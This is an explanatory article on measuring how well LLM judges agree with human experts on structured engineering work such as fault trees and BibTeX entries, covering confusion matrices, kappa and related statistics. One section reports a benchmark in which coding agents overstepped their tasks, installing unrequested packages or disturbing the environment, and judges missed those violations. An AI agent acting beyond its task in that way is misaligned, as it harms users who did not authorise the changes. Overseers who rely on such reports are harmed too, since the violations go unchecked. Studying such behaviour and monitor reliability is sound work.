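# How far LLM judges agree with human experts on structured engineering work, measured with confusion matrices

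## Grading engineering work with a language model, and reading a confusion matrix

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another system, usually also a language model. Its prompt contains the piece of work, a rubric (the grading criteria, in ordinary language) and sometimes a reference answer, and the judge returns a label or a score. The prompt can be very short. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to grade answers to questions about Korean fire-safety regulations. GPT-4o received the question, the fire agency's official answer and the answer under test, and had to return only a 1 or a 0.

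Judges can also compare two candidates or rank a whole list, as described in *From Code to Courtroom*, a review of LLM judges in software engineering (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Grading one piece at a time is the easiest to check against people, because an expert can give the same piece the same kind of label.

*RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on panels of judges, defines a judge as a model, a rubric and a parser, the small program that extracts the score from the model's reply. When the model refuses or garbles the format, the parser typically substitutes a fallback value such as zero, so a formatting failure can look the same in the results as a low score the model actually gave.

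### Why engineers use a judge

Expert review is slow, and there are few experts. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, finding a reasonably complete set of hazards usually takes expert workshops and several review cycles, which become a bottleneck as systems grow. In software engineering, 84% of researchers in a survey cited by He and colleagues agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and specialised knowledge it requires. Their own search, which ended in August 2025, found 42 studies using LLM judges on software tasks: one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025.

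Older automatic measures don't grade engineering work very well. BLEU and similar measures score how closely a text's wording matches a reference, so experts have to write the references, and the scores miss qualities such as usefulness. Tests can check code if someone has written them, but they can't check a list of hazards because it can't be run.

Much of this work is structured output, made of separate typed parts with relations between them, such as the states and transitions of a state machine or the entries of a requirements list. While an essay mostly gets one overall grade, a grader can label every part of a structured piece, which shows where it went wrong and yields enough labels to count. Rubrics in general have moved toward grading separate aspects of the work. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, presents rubric-based grading as a way of breaking overall quality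 into small, interpretable dimensions.

### Fault trees, the running example

Fault tree analysis dates from 1961, when engineers applied it to a missile launch control system. The analyst picks an undesired event, called the top event, and works backward to its causes. Gates join causes to effects. The output of an AND gate occurs if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if any input occurs. Basic events, at the bottom of the tree, have no further causes in the model, and intermediate events lie between them and the top event.

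*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) gives a small example of a safety function that detects a hazard and closes two valves. The function fails if both valves fail or if both detection paths fail. One path depends on two sensors and a logic solver, the other on a sensor and a relay, and losing any one component disables its path. The fault tree has seven basic events and five gates. From it, an engineer can compute the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event.

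NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) stresses that a fault tree covers only the faults the analyst considers realistic, not everything that could go wrong. Two competent engineers can therefore disagree about whether a node belongs in the tree, and a judge that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily mistaken.

### The steps of a validation study

In a validation study, the judge and the experts label the same material, and researchers then compare the labels. Most of what can make the result misleadingly good happens well before the comparison.

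Grading starts by splitting each output into items that each receive one label. For a fault tree, the obvious item is the node, though other splits exist. *CAMB* (2025), a benchmark on aircraft maintenance, splits a tree into levels and tests whether a model can produce the next level down. The reviewers in *JFTA-Bench* (2026) used a checklist for whole trees that covered syntax, the absence of cycles, gate logic and whether each solution corresponds to a leaf. Some of these checks need no judge, since a few lines of code can find a cycle. Whoever makes the split also has to decide whether a node's label covers its position as well as its wording, because a well-described valve failure can still be under the wrong gate.

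A rubric, as *RoPoLL* defines it, sets the attributes to grade, the range of scores for each and the format of the reply. *CAMB* uses three classes for its fault-tree answers, with human graders giving 0 points for no match, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a complete one. The boundaries between classes are hard to define, for example whether a node that names the right component but the wrong failure mode is partly correct or wrong. Experts and judge should work from the same rubric text, as in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), where the expert labelled with the codebook that was also used to prompt the judge. If their rubrics differ, some of the measured disagreement comes from the rubrics.

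Two or more experts then label the items blind, without seeing the judge's labels or each other's. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes a careful version of this, with three annotators competent in the field and a practice round that they discuss and discard.

Blind grading matters because seeing a model's labels can change the labels people choose. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect by having crowdworkers assign themes to 200 quotations, some unaided and some with GPT-4's suggestions. The team scored GPT-4 against the workers' majority labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that drops when a model misses labels or adds spurious ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided workers and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions, even though its own labels were the same in both comparisons. These were crowdworkers on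 a subjective task, and engineers looking at a fault tree may well be less influenced by a model's suggestions, but the paper leaves that open.

Blind labelling takes experts considerably more work, and some studies show them the judge's output instead. In *RobustMAD* (2026), on assistants for industrial inspection, five experts saw the judge's score and explanation for 370 answers and marked whether they agreed. Seeing the score can anchor the experts' judgments, and if the score has more than two levels, a "no" doesn't show which level the expert would have chosen. A workable compromise, from *WhoSaidIt* (2026), is to show the model's output only after the annotators have committed to a first judgment.

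A second expert's labels are partly a measure of how hard the task is. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, a second expert relabelled 100 of the 320 responses, and on one of the codings the two humans agreed with each other only about as well as the judge agreed with the first expert. A judge can't do much better than that, and the disagreement probably comes from the classes themselves.

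The experts then reconcile their differences by majority vote, by discussion or by asking a third person, and the result is the human reference label. It helps if they recorded their reasons, and the protocol in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* requires annotators to quote the passage that decided their label. The original labels are worth keeping because agreement between experts can only be calculated from them. If the experts revisit only the items on which they and the judge differ, measured agreement can rise but can hardly fall, because nobody rechecks the items that the experts and the judge both got wrong.

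Finally, the judge grades the same items under the same rubric, without access to the human labels and with a prompt that wasn't tuned on those items. The evaluators log unreadable replies separately and count how many items received each combination of human label and judge label in a table called the confusion matrix.

### Reading two classes

Suppose that two engineers have reconciled their labels for 200 fault-tree nodes and a judge has graded the same nodes. The numbers are invented.

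| Human label | Judge: correct | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

The judge and the engineers agree on the items in the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which total 152 + 28 = 180 of 200, or 90%. The other two cells count the judge's errors, which are 12 false passes (nodes the judge accepted but the engineers rejected) and 8 false fails (nodes the judge rejected but the engineers accepted). These errors have very different consequences in safety work, because a false fail wastes an engineer's time on a second look, while a false pass can leave a mistake in the analysis.

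Dividing each count by its row total shows how the judge treats nodes that humans called wrong and nodes they called correct. The judge rejected 28 of the 40 wrong nodes, a catch rate of 70%, and accepted 152 of the 160 correct nodes, an acceptance rate of 95%. (With "correct" as the positive class, these rates are called specificity and sensitivity, respectively.) The judge therefore missed 30% of the errors despite agreeing with humans on 90% of the nodes. Agreement is high because most of the nodes were correct, and a judge that accepted every node would reach 80% agreement with a catch rate of zero. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A simpler precaution is to check the totals for each category, and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* flags every table cell in which one category holds at least 90% of the labels.

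Dividing the number of agreements in each column by the column total shows how far to trust the judge's verdicts when there are no engineers' verdicts to compare them with. The judge passed 164 nodes and the engineers agreed on 152 of them, so a pass was right 93% of the time. A fail was right 28 times out of 36, or 78%.

The column figures depend heavily on prevalence, here the share of nodes that are wrong. Give the same judge 200 nodes from a weaker system, half of them wrong, and suppose that it keeps its 70% catch rate and 95% acceptance rate:

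| Human label | Judge: correct | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 125 | 75 | 200 |

A pass is now correct in 95 of 125 cases, or 76%, even though the judge has not changed. Row percentages are therefore more stable from one batch to another, but they will also shift if the new errors are subtler than the old ones.

Sampling can cause the opposite problem. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, stratified by the judge's verdict when choosing 200 answers for human checking, which is a common and sensible way to get enough passes and fails. This fixes the column totals in advance. The column percentages still hold for the full set, but the row percentages hold only if the sample keeps the judge's overall mix of passes and fails, or if they are reweighted.

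### Adding "partly correct"

Engineers often want a "partly correct" class between correct and incorrect. Here are the first 200 nodes again, with 40 of the 160 that counted as correct now marked partly correct.

| Human label | Judge: correct | Judge: partly correct | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 108 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
| Partly correct | 20 | 14 | 6 | 40 |
| Wrong | 3 | 9 | 28 | 40 |
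| Total | 131 | 33 | 36 | 200 |

Agreement is now 108 + 14 + 28 = 150 of 200, or 75%, though merging the first two classes gives back the earlier table. The middle row accounts for most of the lost agreement. The judge labelled only 14 of the 40 partly correct nodes as such and gave full marks to half of the 40. Because the classes have an order, a node's side of the diagonal shows whether the judge was more lenient or harsher than the engineers. The judge gave a better label than the engineers to the 32 nodes below the diagonal and a worse one to the 18 above it, so it leans lenient. Its "partly correct" verdict is also close to useless, since the engineers agreed with only 14 of the 33.

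To calculate false passes and a catch rate from three classes, you have to decide whether "partly correct" counts as acceptable. If it does, there are 12 false passes, as before. If only fully correct nodes are acceptable, there are 23 (the 20 partly correct and 3 wrong nodes that received full marks). Published agreement figures also depend on which classes are used. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a judge sorted model failures into three kinds and matched a human on 39 of 50 items, or 78%. On the two kinds that the paper's argument relied on, it matched on 37 of 40, or over 92%.

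The classes in a confusion matrix need not have an order. Yuan and colleagues had a judge sort wrong answers by cause. It matched the humans on 147 of the 154 cases (95%) where the system had failed to retrieve the needed information, but on only 23 of the 39 (59%) where the system had the information and misused it. This gap would not show in an overall accuracy figure. Readers can also use the printed matrix to check the text, which reports 85% accuracy, although the diagonal adds up to 176 of 200, or 88%.

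### Layouts and positive classes

From here on, every matrix has human labels as rows and judge labels as columns, and "correct" is the positive class. The literature has no standard layout. In a single appendix, Yuan and colleagues put the judge in the rows of one table and the humans in the rows of the next.

Mixing up the rows and columns can reverse a finding. In the table from Chae and colleagues' fire-safety study, the rows show the judge's verdicts. Judge and humans both rejected 27.1% of the answers, the judge alone rejected 10.8%, and the humans alone rejected 0.9%. The humans rejected 28.0% in all, so the judge's catch rate is 27.1 / 28.0, or 97%. A reader who takes the rows for human labels will divide 27.1 by 37.9 instead, get 72%, and conclude that the judge is lenient when it is strict.

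"False positive" and "false negative" are also ambiguous, because their meaning depends on which class is called positive. Chae and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive class, so the 10.8% are false negatives. An inspection team looking for defects would more naturally treat "defect" as the positive class, which would make the same answers false positives. "False fail" means the same thing under either convention.

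## Agreement statistics, worked on a published matrix of 521 items

Most papers reduce the confusion matrix to a single number, usually Cohen's kappa, but very different matrices can produce the same number. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, report both the matrix and the single number, so their study can show what the number leaves out. They asked three language models with web search to write references for 931 papers in BibTeX, LaTeX's bibliography format. A BibTeX entry is a small structured output with typed fields such as author, year and pages, and each field is an item.

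Simple matching rules settled 93.6% of the fields. A judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, labeled the other 1,472. It labeled a value P (partially correct) if it overlapped meaningfully with a true version of the field, S (substituted) if it didn't but clearly came from a different paper, and F (fabricated) otherwise. All three labels count as errors, so mix-ups between them don't change the models' reported accuracy (83.6%), but they do change the breakdown of error types.

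One person then relabelled 521 fields using the same two questions. These came from a pool of 3,476 judged fields, which also covered two later experiments. Rao and Callison-Burch stratified the sample by the judge's label and by the type of field, with a minimum of two items for each combination that occurred. Their matrix has the judge in the rows. Transposed, it reads:

| Human label | Judge: F | Judge: P | Judge: S | Total |
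|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| F (fabricated) | 98 | 1 | 13 | 112 |
| P (partially correct) | 44 | 252 | 16 | 312 |
| S (substituted) | 16 | 12 | 69 | 97 |
| Total | 158 | 265 | 98 | 521 |

### From 80.4% agreement to a kappa of 0.67

The judge and the human agree on 419 of 521 fields, the sum of the diagonal, or 80.4%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If both kept their label frequencies but assigned labels at random, they would both choose F on (112/521) × (158/521) = 6.5% of the fields, P on 30.5%, and S on 3.5%. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.405.

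Kappa is the part of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the two raters actually covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.804 − 0.405) / (1 − 0.405) = 0.67

The human agreed with the judge much more often on some labels than on others, which the overall figures of 80.4% and 0.67 don't show. The human agreed with 252 of the judge's 265 P labels (95%), 70% of its S labels, and 98 of its 158 F labels (62%). The judge labelled 158 fields F, while the human labelled 112, so an uncorrected count of fabrications based on the judge's labels would be about 40% too high. A later section covers the correction.

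Most of the disagreement over F comes from BibTeX entry types, such as "article" or "misc". The judge treated a wrong type as an invention (F), while the human treated it as a near miss (P). This accounts for 37 of the 44 fields that the judge labelled F and the human labelled P. Without those 37, the human agreed with about 81% of the judge's F labels. One more sentence in the rubric might have been enough to settle how to label a wrong type.

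The paper's second explanation doesn't fit its own matrix. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute 29 disagreements to DOIs, the permanent identifiers of papers, and say that the judge labeled a preprint's DOI "substituted" where the human labeled it "partially correct". But only 16 fields in the sample have that pair of labels, so at least 13 of the 29 disagreements must have a different pair.

They also recalculate kappa without entry types and DOIs and get 0.84, which fairly describes agreement on the other seven fields. But excluding fields after seeing where the disagreements are will almost always raise kappa, and 0.67 is still the relevant figure for a user who runs the judge on whole entries.

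### Other coefficients and their assumptions

Kappa assumes that each rater guesses according to their own label frequencies and that all disagreements are equally bad. The second assumption suits F, P and S, which have no natural order, but not "correct", "partly correct" and "wrong", since marking a wrong node "correct" is a bigger mistake than marking it "partly correct".

**Weighted kappa** penalizes a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two labels are. It equals 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance). A two-step error gets twice the penalty of a one-step error under linear weights, and four times the penalty under quadratic weights. For the three-class fault-tree table in the previous section, plain kappa is 0.54, linear weighted kappa is 0.65 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.74. All three values come from the same table, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret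 unless the paper states the weights.

**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), where expected disagreement is calculated from all raters' pooled labels. It handles any number of raters, missing labels and ordered classes. Pooling treats the raters as interchangeable, which seems reasonable for a group of engineers but less so for an engineer and a language model. Fleiss' kappa, a common choice for three or more raters, also pools the labels.

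**Gwet's AC1** assumes that raters guess only on some of the items, and that little of their agreement comes from guessing when one class dominates. For two classes, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of "correct" labels averaged over both raters. (For q classes, it is the sum of π(1 − π) over the classes, divided by q − 1.) Chance agreement is largest when the classes are balanced and shrinks toward zero as one class becomes dominant, whereas Cohen's chance term grows.

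**Prevalence-adjusted kappa**, or PABAK, fixes chance agreement at one half for two classes, whatever the label frequencies. It therefore equals 2 × agreement − 1 and adds no information to raw agreement. The version for q classes sets chance agreement at 1/q.

**The Matthews coefficient** has no model of guessing. It is the correlation between the two sets of labels, which for two classes is

(agreed passes × agreed fails − false passes × false fails) / √(product of the two row totals and the two column totals)

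The coefficient equals kappa when the judge assigns each class as many times as the human does. It is undefined if either of them uses only one class, because the denominator is then zero.

The choice of agreement statistic makes little difference on the BibTeX matrix because no class dominates. Kappa and alpha are both 0.67, the Matthews coefficient is 0.68, PABAK is 0.71 and AC1 is 0.72.

### The kappa paradoxes

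Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes in *High agreement but low kappa* (1990). The first, named in the title, occurs when nearly all items belong to one class. Chance agreement is then close to 1, and a few disagreements can reduce kappa to nearly 0.

The BibTeX data contain a mild case of higher agreement with lower kappa. The judge and human agreed on 96.8% of the 157 titles and 81.5% of the 65 page ranges, yet kappa is 0.54 for titles and 0.67 for page ranges. These figures imply chance agreement of about 0.93 for titles and 0.43 for page ranges.

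In an extreme case, 5% of the nodes in a set are wrong and the judge passes every node. It agrees with the engineers on 95% of the nodes, but chance agreement is also 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so kappa is 0. If a set instead has equal numbers of correct and wrong nodes and a judge errs on 5% of each, agreement is again 95%, but chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.90. The difference in kappa is reasonable, because the first judge catches none of the wrong nodes and the second catches 95% of them.

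The real difficulty is that kappa also moves when the judge stays the same. Consider a judge with a catch rate of 0.90 and an acceptance rate of 0.95:

- If half of the items are wrong, it agrees with the engineers on 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 92.5% of them. Chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is 0.85.
- If 5% are wrong, it agrees on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 94.75%. It now passes 90.75% of all items, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.9075 + 0.05 × 0.0925 = 0.867, and kappa is 0.61.

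Kappa fell even though agreement rose and the judge is just as good at telling correct items from wrong ones. An engineer who tests a judge on a weak model's flawed drafts and then on a strong model's output can expect a similar drop in kappa, even if the judge hasn't gotten worse.

The other coefficients react to these cases in different ways:

| Coefficient | Catch rate 0.90, half the items wrong | Catch rate 0.90, 5% wrong | Passes everything, 5% wrong |
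|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw agreement | 92.5% | 94.75% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.85 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| PABAK | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.85 | 0.64 | undefined |

Statisticians often suggest AC1 and PABAK as remedies for the paradox, and both stay high when wrong items are rare. But both are slightly higher for a judge that catches no errors than for the one that catches nine in ten, although the difference in PABAK disappears with rounding. In safety work, this seems to me a much worse fault than the paradox.

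The second paradox concerns judges that use the labels at different rates from the humans. Suppose that engineers have rejected 40 of 200 nodes, and that four judges grade the same nodes:

| Judge | False passes | False fails | Agreement | Catch rate | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 20 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.38 |
| B | 0 | 40 | 80% | 100% | 0.55 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 87.5% | 50% | 0.55 |
| D | 40 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 0 |

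Judge A rejects as many nodes as the engineers do, and judge B rejects twice as many. Both agree with the engineers on 80% of the nodes, yet B has the higher kappa. Feinstein and Cicchetti found it odd that a mismatch in label frequencies could raise kappa. The result is easier to accept when rating a judge, since B catches every wrong node and A catches only half. The comparison between B and C is more worrying, because their kappas are identical even though C accepts 20 wrong nodes and B accepts none.

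### Near-zero kappas in two benchmarks

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, tested coding agents for overstepping their task, for example by installing packages that nobody asked for. Three annotators labelled 200 agent runs on four yes-or-no criteria, and the majority label was the reference for three judges. Each cell gives raw agreement and then kappa:

| Judge | Reading the right files | Following instructions | Leaving the environment intact | Sparing resources |
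|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 96.5%, 0.85 | 72.0%, 0.37 | 92.5%, −0.01 | 93.5%, −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0%, −0.01 | 70.5%, −0.03 | 74.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

The agreement figures are in the main text and the kappas are in an appendix. There, Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas largely to the prevalence paradox. They argue that violations of the last two criteria were so rare that a few disagreements were enough to make kappa low.

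Agreement of 98.0% on 200 runs means that Claude and the annotators disagreed on four. If they had flagged even one run in common, kappa would have been above 0.3. A kappa of −0.01 therefore means that they never flagged the same run, so Claude missed every violation the annotators found. There were at most three of these, so the result is weak evidence about Claude, but it provides no evidence that the judge works.

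The same arithmetic applies to Gemini-3-Flash, the judge used for the benchmark's published results. Its two figures for environment integrity are consistent with only one result: one side flagged 1 run, the other flagged 14, and no run was flagged by both. The benchmark reports environment violations in up to 53% of runs for one combination of agent and model, but the human check provides no evidence that those flags are correct.

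Rarity doesn't explain the rest of the table either. DeepSeek agreed with the annotators on only 48.0% of runs for resource use. On file reading, Gemini's kappa of 0.85 implies that the annotators put roughly one run in eight in the smaller class. A judge that gave every run the more common label would therefore have agreed with them on about 87% of runs, slightly more than Claude and DeepSeek did.

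*Diagram-MMU* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific diagrams, gives a harmless example of a kappa of zero. Matching rules graded the easy answers, and an LLM judge graded those that the rules couldn't settle. Three annotators checked 200 grades, 130 of them from the rules. Only one of those 130 differed from the human majority's grade, so agreement was 99.2%, but kappa was 0.000. Almost every answer in this group was correct, and kappa is always zero when one side gives every item the same label.

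Kappa was 0.839 for the 70 answers that the LLM judge graded and 0.937 for all 200 answers, which is higher than in either group alone. Pooling raised kappa because nearly all the answers that the rules graded were correct, while most of those that the judge graded seem to have been incorrect, so the combined set is more balanced than either group. The 0.839 figure is the better measure of the judge, since the rules graded the other 130 answers.

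### Whether to keep kappa

The main argument for keeping kappa is that it can identify judges that look better on raw agreement than they are. The coding benchmark's agreement table shows none of its problems, which are obvious in the appendix. Kappa is also familiar, easy to compute from any printed matrix, and usable for comparing several judges on the same items, since prevalence is then the same for all of them.

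The arguments against kappa are that it changes with prevalence, so values from different datasets aren't comparable, and that it gives false passes and false fails the same weight. Its model of chance is also hard to defend for a language model, which doesn't assign labels at random in fixed proportions. Judges B and C are probably the strongest argument for dropping kappa, because no engineer would consider them equally good.

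Catch rate and acceptance rate avoid most of these problems. Together with the prevalence, they determine the whole two-class matrix, and therefore kappa and every other coefficient, whereas nobody can recover the two rates from kappa alone. Reporting kappa beside the matrix then does little harm. A near-zero kappa is a reason to check how many wrong items the judge caught before attributing the value to the prevalence paradox.

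### Verbal bands and the human benchmark

Many papers translate kappa into words, usually with the scale from Landis and Koch (1977). *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) lists its bands as "poor" below 0, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch conceded that the divisions were arbitrary, and authors disagree about where they lie. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, use a threshold of 0.70 for "substantial" agreement, so their 0.67 falls below it.

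The verbal labels for kappa are nearly meaningless because they change with prevalence, the share of items that are wrong. The judge with a catch rate of 0.90 and an acceptance rate of 0.95 is "almost perfect" (0.85) when half of the items are wrong, "substantial" (0.61) at 5%, "moderate" (0.49) at 3%, and "fair" (0.25) at 1%.

A better baseline is how well human experts agree with each other on the same items. Han and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea, in which three human annotators and 54 language models compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and scored each as wrong, partly right or right. The average kappa between pairs of human annotators was 0.801.

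Models first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 did. Correlation isn't enough because it ignores constant differences between scores. In one of the paper's illustrations, a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45. The second test therefore took each model's average kappa with the three humans and measured how many standard deviations it was from the average kappa among the humans. Of the 36 models, 23 were within one standard deviation of the human average and 4 were more than one standard deviation above it.

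The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of humans, so the cutoff between "human-like" and better is imprecise. The top four models had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, hardly different from 0.801.

A judge can still agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. Suppose two engineers each label 90% of nodes correctly and make their mistakes independently, on a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong nodes. They agree with each other on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the nodes, for a kappa of 0.64. A perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%, for a kappa of 0.80. A judge that only matches the agreement between humans may therefore still have a good deal of room for improvement.

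Matching the kappa between two engineers also doesn't show that a judge makes the same kinds of mistakes as they do. The engineers may differ mostly over borderline nodes, while the judge passes nodes that both of them would reject at once. Ruling this out requires checking the matrix cells and reading some of the items in them.

Agreement should also be measured the same way for the judge and the annotators. Bo and colleagues compare the judge's 0.839 with their annotators' 0.805, but the judge was scored against a majority vote, while the annotators were compared with each other individually. A majority of three is less noisy than any one of its members, so the judge had the easier target. Han and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the judge's kappa over the individual annotators.

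### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues (2025) proposed a test that asks directly whether a judge could replace one of the human annotators. It works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside and use the others as the reference.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or the absent annotator is closer to the reference.
3. Test whether the judge does at least as well as the annotator, minus an allowance called epsilon. The allowance reflects the fact that a judge is cheaper than a person.
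4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.

A judge's winning rate is the share of annotators against whom it succeeds, and the judge passes if that rate is 0.5 or more. The recommended epsilon is 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.20 for experts, whose time costs more.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to German law exams. It used 45 solutions to case problems, 15 by students working without AI, 15 by students using it and 15 by language models. Five reviewers shared the blind grading, with three grades per solution, and six LLM judges graded the same solutions. On the students' solutions, with or without AI, GPT-5.4-mini and Opus 4.7 passed with winning rates of 0.60, or three of the five reviewers. Two other judges reached 0.40, and the remaining two reached 0.20 at most.

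Nagl and colleagues also ran a version that used the grade from the person who wrote the problem as the reference. GPT-5.4-mini again had a winning rate of 0.60 on solutions by humans, but its rate on solutions by language models was 0.00. All six judges had lower rates on the model-written solutions. In engineering, the fault trees and specifications that a judge grades will mostly come from models, so a judge that has passed a test on human work needs a separate test on model output.

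These winning rates are all very imprecise. Each reviewer graded 7 to 21 of the relevant solutions, while Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate of 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95.

The test also depends on the quality of its annotators. The three blind grades for a solution were on average 23.9 points apart on a 100-point scale, and when reviewers differ that much, it isn't hard for an LLM judge to agree with them about as well as they agree with each other. In fault-tree work, a pass would mean more if the engineers had first shown that they could agree.

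### Sampling error and clustered items

The rates that matter most in a validation study are often measured on very few items. If 5% of 200 nodes are wrong, the catch rate is measured on only 10 nodes. A judge that catches 9 of them has a catch rate of 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.60 to 0.98. The Wilson interval is reliable for small counts, whereas the textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives an impossible upper limit of 1.09. If the judge catches 90 of 100 wrong nodes, the Wilson interval narrows to 0.83 to 0.94, but getting 100 wrong nodes at 5% prevalence requires 2,000 labelled nodes, or a sample that deliberately includes more of the wrong ones.

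In the running example from the previous section, the judge caught 28 of the 40 wrong nodes, or 70%. The confidence interval for that rate is 55% to 82%, so the judge may be missing anywhere from 18% to 45% of the errors.

On the BibTeX matrix, the human agreed with 62% of the judge's F labels (interval 54% to 69%) and 95% of its P labels (92% to 97%), a gap far too large to be due to chance. Kappa is 0.67, with an interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.73 for these 521 fields, so there is little point in arguing over whether it falls short of a 0.70 threshold.

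All these intervals assume that the items are independent, but the parts of a structured output rarely are. If a judge misunderstands the top event of a fault tree, it will probably misgrade several nodes below it. The models' own errors in BibTeX entries are also correlated. When the venue was wrong, the DOI was wrong 98% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch sensibly resampled in clusters to get the intervals for their accuracy figures.

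A standard formula converts clustered items into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective sample = number of items / (1 + (items per tree − 1) × intra-tree correlation)

The intra-tree correlation is 0 if the judge's errors are spread over the trees at random, and 1 if it gets each tree entirely right or wrong. For 200 nodes in trees of 20 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 200 nodes provide about as much information as 69 independent nodes. The margin of error on 90% agreement therefore grows from about 4 percentage points to about 7.

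Sampling more trees helps more than grading more nodes in each tree. Five nodes from each of 40 trees also make 200, but with the same correlation they give as much information as about 143 independent nodes. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because an engineer may have to read a whole tree to grade five of its nodes.

The correlation is usually unknown before the study. The simplest remedy is to bootstrap whole trees by repeatedly drawing them at random with replacement, recalculating the catch rate or kappa each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With only ten trees, even this interval is rough and tends to be too narrow.

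## Fault trees, where correct nodes can form a wrong tree

The links between a fault tree's nodes cause clustering, but much of the analysis is also in them, so a tree can give a badly wrong answer even when every node in it is correct. Grading the nodes still finds many errors, but it must be combined with a list of the expected nodes and a check of the logic that joins them.

### A cooling system with two trains

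Kim, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition*, use the example of an auxiliary cooling system with two redundant trains, each containing a pump and a heat exchanger. Suppose that both trains also run on the same power supply. The fault tree then has nine nodes:

- Cooling fails (OR)
  - Shared power fails
  - Cooling trains fail (AND)
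    - Train A fails (OR)
      - Pump A fails
      - Heat exchanger A fails
    - Train B fails (OR)
      - Pump B fails
      - Heat exchanger B fails

Suppose each pump and heat exchanger fails with probability 0.01, the power supply fails with probability 0.001 (the figures are invented), and all failures are independent. A train works only if both of its components work, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. Both trains fail with probability 0.0199², or about 0.0004. Power failure adds 0.001, so the probability of the top event is about 0.0014.

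Suppose a language model generates this tree but leaves out the power failure. The eight remaining nodes are all correct, yet the calculated probability of the top event is about 0.0004, roughly 3.5 times too low. Suppose instead that the model includes all nine events but uses an OR gate where the AND gate belongs. Every event label is still correct, but any one of the five failures now stops the cooling, so the probability is 1 − 0.999 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.04, which is 29 times too high.

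In safety work the omission is probably the worse error, although it gives a failure probability closer to the correct one. It makes the system look safer than it is and hides the only single failure that can stop the cooling. The incorrect OR gate makes the system look less safe than it is, and an engineer who sees 0.04 for a system with two trains is likely to ask why.

A missing node can make a system look safer or riskier, because it removes a way to fail under an OR gate but a safeguard under an AND gate. In *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024) asked a customised GPT-4 for the fault tree of an aircraft's wheel brakes, and it never included the emergency brakes as a further layer of redundancy. The tree therefore overstates the risk, since it shows all braking being lost after two systems fail instead of three.

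### Matching generated nodes to reference nodes

Before grading a node, the evaluators have to decide which reference node it corresponds to, if any. Two people rarely word an event the same way, so exact text matching misses many matches. In *ACE* (2026), Venkatesh, Oudmans and Zurfluh faced the same problem with bowtie diagrams, which show the causes of a critical event on one side and its consequences on the other. They converted each label into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted two labels as a match if their similarity was at least 0.75. They chose this threshold by experiment, and their scores for the generated diagrams depend on it.

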